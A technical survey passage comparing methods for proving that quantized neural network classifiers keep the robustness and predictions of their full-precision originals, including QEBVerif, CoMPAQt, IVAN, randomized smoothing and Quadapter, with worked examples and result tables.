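Kiselev's boundary study, discussed earlier, used the same condition at single inputs. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) applies a similar condition to algorithmic recourse, which tells people what they would need to change to get a different automated decision. If the new decision has only a narrow lead, quantization may reverse it, and the advice then fails. The proposed remedy includes a training term that widens the lead at the recommended inputs. This increases $m$ instead of reducing $d$, but a wider lead at one point doesn't guarantee a wider margin over a region.

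### Why subtracting two sets of bounds works badly

A simple way to find $d$ is to compute an interval for each score in each network and subtract one from the other, but the result can be much larger than necessary because this method doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same input. For example, if two identical networks both have a score between 0 and 1, subtraction gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference, although the true difference is always zero.

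Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. Write $W$ and $x$ for a layer's original weights and inputs, and $\hat W$ and $\hat x$ for the quantized ones. Then

$$\hat W\hat x - Wx = \hat W(\hat x - x) + (\hat W - W)\,x.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this layer's weights. For two identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) includes an example where this method bounds the difference at exactly zero, which proves the two networks equivalent.

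*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that the method gives tighter bounds when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. Post-training quantization (PTQ) usually meets both conditions. Quantization-aware training (QAT) can move weights much further than rounding alone, which should make the bounds looser.

### Following the error through a small network

Zhang, Song and Sun designed the method in *QEBVerif* for networks with rounded weights and rounded activations. Earlier differential methods could handle rounded weights but not rounded activations. The new method works as follows:

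1. It computes an interval for every neuron in each network separately.
2. It finds the difference between the two networks' inputs.
3. At each layer, it applies the formula above, adds the difference in the biases, and allows for half a grid step of activation rounding.
4. It works out how the ReLU in one network and the clamp in the other change that difference. If both neurons are certain to be positive and below the upper limit, the difference passes through unchanged. If both are certain to output zero, it disappears. Other combinations have their own rules, with 18 cases in all.

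The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes $1.2x_1 - 0.2x_2$. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 changes this to $1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$. In the region checked, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6. The difference between the two networks at this neuron lies between about −0.194 and 0.133, an interval 0.328 wide. Activation rounding accounts for 0.25 of that width.

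The region contains only 49 possible integer inputs, so we can also run both networks on all of them and compare the bounds with the true range:

| Method | Lowest change in the output | Highest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate intervals | −0.354 | 0.330 |
| Propagating the difference | −0.245 | 0.118 |
| Running all 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 |

Propagation nearly halves the width of the interval, but the resulting $d$ of 0.245 is still about 60% larger than the true maximum. A second version of the method keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, which usually makes them tighter.

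If propagation can't prove that the difference stays below a chosen limit, a mixed-integer program searches for an input where the difference exceeds it. The program describes both networks and the region exactly, so with enough time it either finds such an input or proves that there is none. It also includes the difference intervals for the hidden neurons, which narrow the search.

### How large the bounds are in practice

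The experiments used PTQ on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and on five digit classifiers, at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. For the digit classifiers, the next table gives the average width of the interval for the predicted class's score, over 30 images with perturbations of up to 3 grey levels. The last four columns show results from the formula-based version.

| Hidden layers | Separate intervals, 8-bit | Propagated, 4-bit | Propagated, 6-bit | Propagated, 8-bit | Propagated, 10-bit |
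|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 7.95 | 3.14 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Two of 100 | 24.58 | 7.11 | 3.11 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Three of 100 | 55.42 | 14.90 | 5.33 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Two of 512 | 32.43 | 11.11 | 3.99 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| Four of 1,024 | 226.1 | 50.30 | 12.67 | 6.20 | 5.68 |

An interval centred on zero has width $2d$, so the widths are a rough guide to the margin an image would need if the other classes' scores move by similar amounts. The widths grow quickly with depth because each layer can amplify earlier errors. Going from 8 to 10 bits makes the grid four times finer but reduces the widths by only 8% to 16%. Most of the width at 10 bits must therefore come from something other than rounding to the grid, most likely slack in the analysis.

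A result from Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, makes these margins easier to interpret. Classifiers often convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the top class has a probability of at least $p$, its score leads every other by at least

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the 8-bit network with one hidden layer, a margin of 1.02 corresponds to a probability of about 73.5%. For the 8-bit network with four layers of 1,024 units, a margin of 6.20 corresponds to about 99.8%. Each network would need this confidence at every input in the region, not just at the unperturbed image. At 4 bits, the four-layer network would need a margin of about 50, which is practically unattainable. Rounding to 4 bits may still preserve the network's robustness, but this bound can't be used to prove it.

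Teuber and colleagues also explain that a bound on the difference between two networks doesn't by itself show that they always predict the same class, because even a tiny difference can change the class where the scores are nearly tied. In their tests, tracking the difference didn't help prove that two networks always agree, but it helped a great deal when agreement was required only where the original network was confident. Their tool then certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN. They tested pruned and otherwise similar networks, not integer-quantized ones.

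### What QEBVerif settled

The main experiment covered four of the digit classifiers and one ACAS Xu network. Propagation alone proved 60.19% of the error limits tested. Adding the mixed-integer search raised the share settled to 85.67%, and adding the hidden neurons' difference intervals raised it to 88.59%, with one hour allowed per problem.

These percentages don't measure how often quantization preserved robustness. The search can settle a problem by finding an input that breaks the limit, and the limits were preset values, from 1 to 8 for digits, not based on the images' margins. For classifiers, *QEBVerif* also bounds only the predicted class's score. The margin condition needs bounds on the rival scores too, because a rival could overtake the predicted class even if the predicted class's score didn't change. An engineer could repeat the analysis for each class to get those bounds,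 or bound the predicted class's lead directly.

The paper compares quantization error with robustness on the digit classifier with one hidden layer. As the perturbations grew, the 4-bit network became less robust and its quantization error increased, while the 8-bit network's error barely changed. Zhang and colleagues present this as a possible correlation and don't derive a robustness guarantee from the error bounds.

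### Bounds that work only near the input

Debbas and colleagues compared the formula-based version of this method with zonotopes on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. They compute a zonotope for each network separately and then subtract, which should in principle lose the advantage of tracking the difference. Their stronger version makes up for this with a tighter model of rounding and clamping and extra constraints that exclude impossible values. At a distance of 3/256, its intervals were 1.4 wide on average, compared with 8.5 for the formula-based version. At 13/256 the formula-based version gave narrower intervals, averaging 74.0 compared with 111.9, and at 26/256 the averages were 435.0 and 705.6.

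At a distance of 19/256, the zonotope widths at different bit-widths differed by less than 0.3%, although a 10-bit grid is 16 times finer than a 6-bit one. The bounds at that distance therefore provide almost no information about quantization and mostly measure how much each network's output might vary over the region. With current single-pass methods, the margin condition is practical mainly for small regions, but the plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds per problem, so an engineer could use them to verify the easy cases first.

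### Finding where the two networks can disagree

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't check one region at a time. Their system, CoMPAQt, considers every possible input and asks how large a lead the quantized network can have when it disagrees with the original. For each class $c$, it computes a threshold

$$t_c = \max_x\Big[q_c(x) - \max_{j\ne c} q_j(x)\Big]$$

over all inputs that the quantized network assigns to $c$ and the original does not. If the quantized network predicts $c$ with a lead above $t_c$, the original must predict $c$ too. The device can check this without running the original, because it has already computed the quantized scores.

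If quantization changes no score by more than $d$ on any input, the threshold is at most $2d$, because the quantized network can score $c$ at most $2d$ higher than any class $j$ that the original network scores at least as high as $c$. The threshold can be much lower than $2d$ because it depends only on inputs where the networks disagree.

In the toy network, the threshold for the first class is about 0.057. At (0.8, 0), the 4-bit network predicts the first class with a lead of 0.123, so the original must agree. At (0.7, 0), the lead is only 0.057, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and the networks disagree. The 4-bit network never gives the second class a lead of more than 0.01, and at (0.699, 0.033) it predicts the second class with exactly that lead while the original predicts the first. The threshold for this class is therefore 0.01, and no prediction of it can exceed that.

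### Replacing the staircase with a band

Computing the threshold exactly is impractical for real networks. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's exact encoding, an 8-bit neuron needs ten yes-or-no variables (eight for its steps and two for clipping at the bottom and top), while an ordinary ReLU needs one.

CoMPAQt replaces the steps with a sloping band that extends half a grid step above and below the unrounded value. With a grid step of 0.1, for example, a neuron's sum of 3.74 rounds to 3.7, but the band allows any output from 3.69 to 3.79. The band is a parallelogram, and only the two variables for clipping remain. If the neuron can't reach its upper limit, CoMPAQt drops one of those variables. If it can reach the limit but a trapezoid would cover the clipped part with little error, CoMPAQt uses the trapezoid and also drops a variable.

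These shapes contain every output the real neuron could produce, plus some that it couldn't. The computed threshold may therefore be too high but not too low, even if the solver runs out of time and returns its best upper bound. A threshold that is too high causes unnecessary checks but no missed disagreements.

CoMPAQt also bounds the difference between matching neurons in the two networks, much as differential verification does. On an 8-bit network for credit data, the encoding gave an average threshold after 1.5 hours of 3.38 without these bounds or the simplified shapes, and 1.14 with both.

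### Falling back to higher precision

When the 8-bit network's lead is too small, CoMPAQt moves to a more precise network. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network predicts the class with a lead of 2. That lead is below the 12-bit threshold too, so the device skips the 12-bit network and runs the 16-bit one. If no quantized network has a large enough lead, the device runs the original network. Either way, it returns the class that the original would have chosen.

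The next table covers four networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen quantized with PTQ. Two classify records, one to predict income from census data and the other to predict whether a credit-card holder will default. The savings are relative to running the full-precision network and are calculated from the published computation figures, which include only multiplications.

| Network | 8-bit agreement with the original | Test inputs clearing the 8-bit threshold | Test inputs clearing the 12-bit threshold | Saving, starting at 8 bits | Saving, starting at 12 bits |
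|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, two layers of 50 | 98.69% | 64.05% | 96.27% | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |
| Credit, two layers of 50 | 99.82% | 80.75% | 99.04% | 6.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Digits, two layers of 50 | 98.66% | 13.95% | 90.98% | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Digits, convolutional | 99.03% | 15.0% | 94.86% | 3.0 times | 3.6 times |

On images of digits, the 8-bit networks agreed with their originals about 99% of the time, but the thresholds could guarantee agreement for only about one image in seven. Because a device that starts at 8 bits usually has to run a second network, starting at 12 bits takes less computation overall. Across all their PTQ and QAT experiments, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report 100% consistency with average computation 3.8 times lower than at full precision.

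The networks are small because the analysis has to cover every possible input. CoMPAQt models the weighted sums in 32-bit floating point, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a chip that uses only integers.

### Agreement preserves robustness, at a price

If a verifier has proved that the original network predicts class $c$ throughout a region, any system that predicts the same class as the original on every input also predicts $c$ throughout that region. The proof carries over without requiring a margin, and this holds for any region, including those verified after deployment. Other properties that depend only on the predicted class are preserved too. The system also reproduces the original's errors and counterexamples, so it doesn't gain any robustness that rounding might have added.

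Even rare disagreements can matter when a network controls something continuously, because each decision affects the next input. In 10,000 simulated ACAS Xu encounters, the aircraft's path under plain PTQ differed from its path under the full-precision networks by an average of 18,202 feet at 12 bits and 4,669 feet at 16 bits. With CoMPAQt's fallback, the paths were identical, and the multiplications used about one-sixth of the computational resources needed at full precision.

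The method saves computation on average at inference, but it needs more memory because the device must store the original network and every quantized version. With versions at 8, 12, 16 and 32 bits, that comes to 68 bits per weight, more than twice the original's memory. Running time varies by input, and an input that passes through all four networks takes about 1.8 times as long as running the original alone. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen recommend the method for devices that have room for the high-precision networks but need to save computational resources such as power. It doesn't suit devices that need quantization because the original network won't fit.

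The ensemble proposed for smaller devices has up to four low-precision networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. The device tries them in turn until one clears its threshold. If none does, it returns the first network's answer with a warning. On average, 99.994% of test inputs cleared a threshold, and the ensemble used 4.1 times fewer resources than full precision. That figure comes from the census and credit data, not images.

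The ensemble's guarantee is also weaker, because an answer that clears a threshold matches that of the full-precision version of the member that gave it, which may not be the verified original. To extend a robustness proof to those answers, an engineer would have to verify the full-precision version of every member on the same region. Answers that come with a warning would still have no guarantee.

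## Reusing the original proof and choosing bit-widths that preserve it

Bounds on the difference between two networks are often too loose to extend a proof, and CoMPAQt's strongest guarantee requires the device to store the original network. Without retraining, engineers can instead verify the quantized network itself, using the original proof to save time, or look for bit-widths at which the property still holds.

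### An old proof as the plan for a new one

Branch and bound produces a tree of splits that a verifier can reuse. At each split, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron and considers two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. The original problem is at the root of the tree, and the settled cases are at the leaves.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) starts the proof for the quantized network from this tree. Its tool, IVAN, recomputes the bounds at each leaf with the new weights and splits any leaf that the new bounds don't settle. The tree only records which neurons to split, and both networks have the same neurons, so the leaves still cover every possibility. The new proof doesn't rely on the old bounds, so it is as sound as one made from scratch.

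IVAN also prunes the tree. Each split creates two cases, and IVAN scores the split by the smaller of the two increases in the lower bound on the margin. If the score is too low, IVAN removes the split and keeps only one of the two branches below it. In the paper's example, which uses a network with four ReLU neurons, the original proof tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. Verifying the altered network takes nine bound computations from scratch, five starting from the old leaves, and three starting from the pruned tree.

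### How much change the tree tolerates

Ugare and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the last layer's weights leaves the tree valid. Let $LB$ be the lower bound on the margin that the tree gives for the original network. Let $C$ be the vector that subtracts a rival's score from the correct class's score, and let $\eta$ be the greatest Euclidean length that the verifier's bounds allow for the last layer's input. The size of the weight change is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If that size is at most $\delta$, and

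$$\delta \le \frac{|LB|}{\lVert C\rVert_2\,\eta},$$

then the tree proves the property for the changed network exactly when it does so for the original.

Suppose the last layer has 2,560 weights between −1 and 1, the margin is at least 0.8 and η is 10. Since $C$ contains one 1 and one −1, its length is √2, and the limit on δ is about 0.057. Rounding to a 16-bit grid changes the weights by at most 0.0008 in total, far below the limit. Rounding to an 8-bit grid can change them by up to 0.20, and typically by about 0.11, so the theorem no longer applies.

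The theorem covers only the last layer, but post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds every layer. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the networks in the experiments, and whether a tree remains useful for them has to be tested.

### Why IVAN saves less time at 8 bits

The next table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same verifier starting from scratch. The last two columns show the speedup from reusing the tree without pruning it or changing the order of splits.

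| Network | Training | IVAN, int16 | IVAN, int8 | Tree reuse only, int16 | Tree reuse only, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 4.43 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 1.07 |
| MNIST, convolutional | certified | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | adversarial | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | certified | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | certified | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.15 |

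IVAN gained less at int8 than at int16 on all five networks, which suggests that the proofs differ more as the rounding gets coarser. If a large tree worked unchanged, reuse alone would nearly halve the work, because about half of a tree's nodes are leaves. At int8, reuse saved little, and it made verification slower on the wide network. Probably many of the old cases needed further splits, or the old splits were no longer good choices.

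The proofs for the original and int8 networks still have a lot in common. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN's speedups ranged from 1.29x to 1.97x, much like those at int8. With changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks.

The exact speedups depend on a few hard problems. On the fully connected network at int16, one problem took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN. Excluding that problem would lower the speedup from 4.43 to about 2.7, much closer to the int8 figure.

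### What IVAN's verdicts imply about robustness

The verdicts are also evidence on whether 8-bit rounding weakens a network. Across the five networks, IVAN found counterexamples for 84 of 384 problems at both int16 and int8. It proved 255 problems at int16 and 250 at int8, and the rest timed out. The published table mislabels at least one row, which could change each proof count by one. The small drop in proofs at int8 came with more timeouts but no more counterexamples, though the vulnerable images may differ between the two bit-widths.

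Three of these networks had certified training, so they are a useful check on the sharp drop that Xu and Singh reported. On the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, IVAN proved 76 of 96 problems at int16 and 75 at int8. At the same ε, Xu and Singh's certified accuracy was 25 percentage points lower at int8 than at half precision. IVAN's results include no full-precision baseline, but they suggest that a sharp loss between 16 and 8 bits is less likely to be a general effect of PTQ.

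However, these results probably apply only to rounded weights. Ugare and colleagues describe quantization as a change in the weights and never mention rounding the activations. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input makes an ordinary ReLU linear, but a ReLU with rounded output would still be a step function. The proofs therefore don't cover a device that does all its arithmetic in integers.

IVAN can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Input splitting works with any activation function but scales poorly to images. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, it was 9.5 times faster at int16 and 3.1 times faster at int8 than verifying from scratch. Input splitting may be easier than neuron splitting to extend to rounded activations.

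### Certifying a vote under random noise

Branch and bound can't handle networks the size of a standard ImageNet classifier, but randomized smoothing can. It replaces the classifier with a vote. A program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. Moving the input slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change many votes. If a class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ of winning each vote, it remains the winner for every input within a Euclidean distance of

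$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, extend this certificate to a quantized network. Suppose the two networks disagree on a noisy copy with a probability of at most ζ. Quantization can then lower the winning class's probability by at most ζ, so the quantized network has a certified radius of at least

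$$R_q = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta).$$

With σ = 1, $p$ = 0.80 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.84 to 0.81. The loss depends on how decisive the vote was:

| Probability of the winning class, $p$ | Radius before quantization | Radius certified after, with ζ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.01 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.05 |

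The radius is smaller because the method assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement takes a vote from the winning class. The quantized network may be just as robust as the original. The radius shrinks most when $p$ is close to 1, so the method runs a new vote on the quantized network for those inputs.

Estimating ζ takes fewer samples than estimating $p$ because the statistical uncertainty is smaller near 0 than near one half. Estimating a probability to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. The method also reuses the original noise, so it only runs the quantized network and compares its predictions with the stored ones. On a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, the method reduced the time to certify 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from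 53.93 hours to 40.58.

### How often the 8-bit networks disagreed

The average bound on disagreement at int8 was between 0.006 and 0.01 across nine combinations of network and noise level. Each estimate used 1,000 samples, so even zero disagreements would give a bound of about 0.007 at 99.9% confidence, the level used in the main experiments. The networks therefore hardly ever disagreed in most settings, and the bound mainly reflects the number of samples.

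Ugare and colleagues report average certified radii only for the quantized networks. With σ = 1, the averages were 0.565 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet. The accuracy of the vote, which they report both before and after quantization, rose from 55.6% to 56.2% for ResNet-110 and fell from 48.8% to 48.6% for ResNet-50, a change of three images and one image out of 500.

This may be only weak evidence that 8-bit PTQ is harmless, because little of each network may have been quantized. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts fully connected layers but not convolutions. Unless they changed that setting, nearly all of each ResNet stayed in full precision. That would explain why int8 caused no more disagreement than 16-bit floating point, which is normally much more precise.

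Smoothing has an advantage over IVAN because its certificate applies to whatever function the network computes, including any rounding of activations. But the guarantee is statistical (99.8% confidence in these experiments) and covers the vote, not a single run of the network, so a small device would have to run the network many times for each input. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* makes this more practical by doing the whole smoothing procedure in integers, with a reported speedup of four to five times over floating-point smoothing and comparable accuracy.

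### Searching for bit-widths and checking them

Instead of fixing the bit-width first and then verifying the result, a developer can search for one that preserves the property. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, let the bit-width vary from layer to layer and alternate between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits at which the quantized network agrees with the original on a stored list of inputs.
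2. A program that checks C code searches the neighbourhood of each chosen sample for an input that the quantized network classifies differently. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the search starts again.

If the check finds no disagreement, the two networks agree throughout those neighbourhoods, so any robustness proof for the original there also holds for the quantized network. Checking each candidate bit-width separately also avoids assuming that more bits are always safer, which Giacobbe and colleagues showed to be false.

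The method succeeded in 12 of the 14 reported runs. For five ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, it chose between 5 and 14 bits per layer. For two digit classifiers, one with layers of 10 neurons and one with layers of 25 and 10, it chose 3 or 4 bits. The digit runs succeeded only when at most 10 randomly chosen pixels could change, and the two runs in which all 784 pixels could change timed out.

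Every successful run finished in one iteration, so the checker never rejected a candidate and the experiments didn't test the refinement step. The guarantee is also narrow, because Matos and colleagues checked only one sample per class. The original and quantized networks disagreed on some inputs outside that guarantee. Accuracy fell from 91.98% to 86.7% on the smaller digit classifier and from 93.33% to 83.33% on a tiny iris classifier. The C programs for the original and quantized networks differ only in their weights and biases, so this method doesn't cover rounded activations either.

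### Working backward from the property

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2024) avoids repeated checks of the whole network by computing how much error each layer can tolerate. Its tool, Quadapter, starts from the requirement that the correct class has the highest score and works backward through the layers. For each layer, it takes the bounds on the layer's values in the original network and widens them as far as a mixed-integer program can prove safe. The remaining full-precision layers always choose the correct class for values within the widened bounds.

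Quadapter then quantizes one layer at a time, from input to output. It tries the fewest fractional bits first and adds more until the layer's possible values, including the effect of earlier rounding, lie inside the safe region. If a neuron's values originally ran from 1 to 3 and the safe region runs from 0.5 to 3.5, a rounding that changes the neuron's range to 0.8–3.1 passes, but a range of 0.3–3.1 fails because it extends below 0.5. After each layer passes, the partly quantized network still has the property, so the fully quantized network has it once the last layer passes.

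Zhang and colleagues tested 50 images per network at five distances, or 250 problems per network. A relaxed version of the tool lets a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer leave the safe region but still requires a proof at the output. The next table gives the number of successes, the average bits per layer from first to last, and the average accuracy of the quantized networks.

| Network | Original accuracy | Strict: successes | Bits | Accuracy | Relaxed: successes | Bits | Accuracy |
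|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 100 | 97.79% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| MNIST, two of 100 | 97.63% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| MNIST, three of 100 | 97.39% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| MNIST, two of 512 | 98.17% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one of 100 | 87.86% | 250 | 6, 4 | 78.54% | 250 | 4, 4 | 83.89% |
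| Fashion-MNIST, two of 100 | 88.45% | 249 | 8, 6, 3 | 79.43% | 248 | 5, 4, 4 | 84.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three of 100 | 87.22% | 180 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 74.23% | 222 | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 85.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two of 512 | 88.7% | 221 | 8, 7, 3 | 75.98% | 220 | 4, 4, 4 | 83.07% |

The strict version succeeded on 1,801 of 2,000 problems and the relaxed version on 1,874. A fast incomplete verifier had already proved the original network robust on every problem, so these were probably among the easier ones. Even so, the results show that rounding the weights to 4 bits often preserves provable robustness at individual images.

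The first layer seems to need the most bits mainly because of how the tool works. Each backward step underestimates the safe region, so the underestimate is largest at the first layer. The relaxed version reduced that layer from 8 bits to 4 in the networks with layers of 512, which suggests that the extra bits compensated for loose bounds. On the networks with three hidden layers, most of the remaining failures occurred because the computed region was too small, so a failure doesn't rule out suitable bit-widths.

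Like IVAN and CEG4N, Quadapter rounds only the weights and biases. An engineer who also rounds the activations would need to verify the resulting integer network separately.

Each success is a separate set of bit-widths that preserves robustness for one image at one distance. The resulting network can misclassify other images, and accuracy fell by up to 13 percentage points. A developer with many guarantees to preserve needs one set of bit-widths that works for all of them.

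Quadapter has a version that does this for another property, the absence of backdoors. A backdoor is a small patch that makes a network assign a chosen class to almost any image containing it. Quadapter samples many images and looks for one set of bit-widths that satisfies the requirements for all of them. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it succeeded on 182 of 200 problems. However, the first layer needed 12 to 15 bits on average, compared with 6 to 8 for robustness at a single image on the same networks. Part of that increase may come from the property itself, because the pixels in a patch can take any value.
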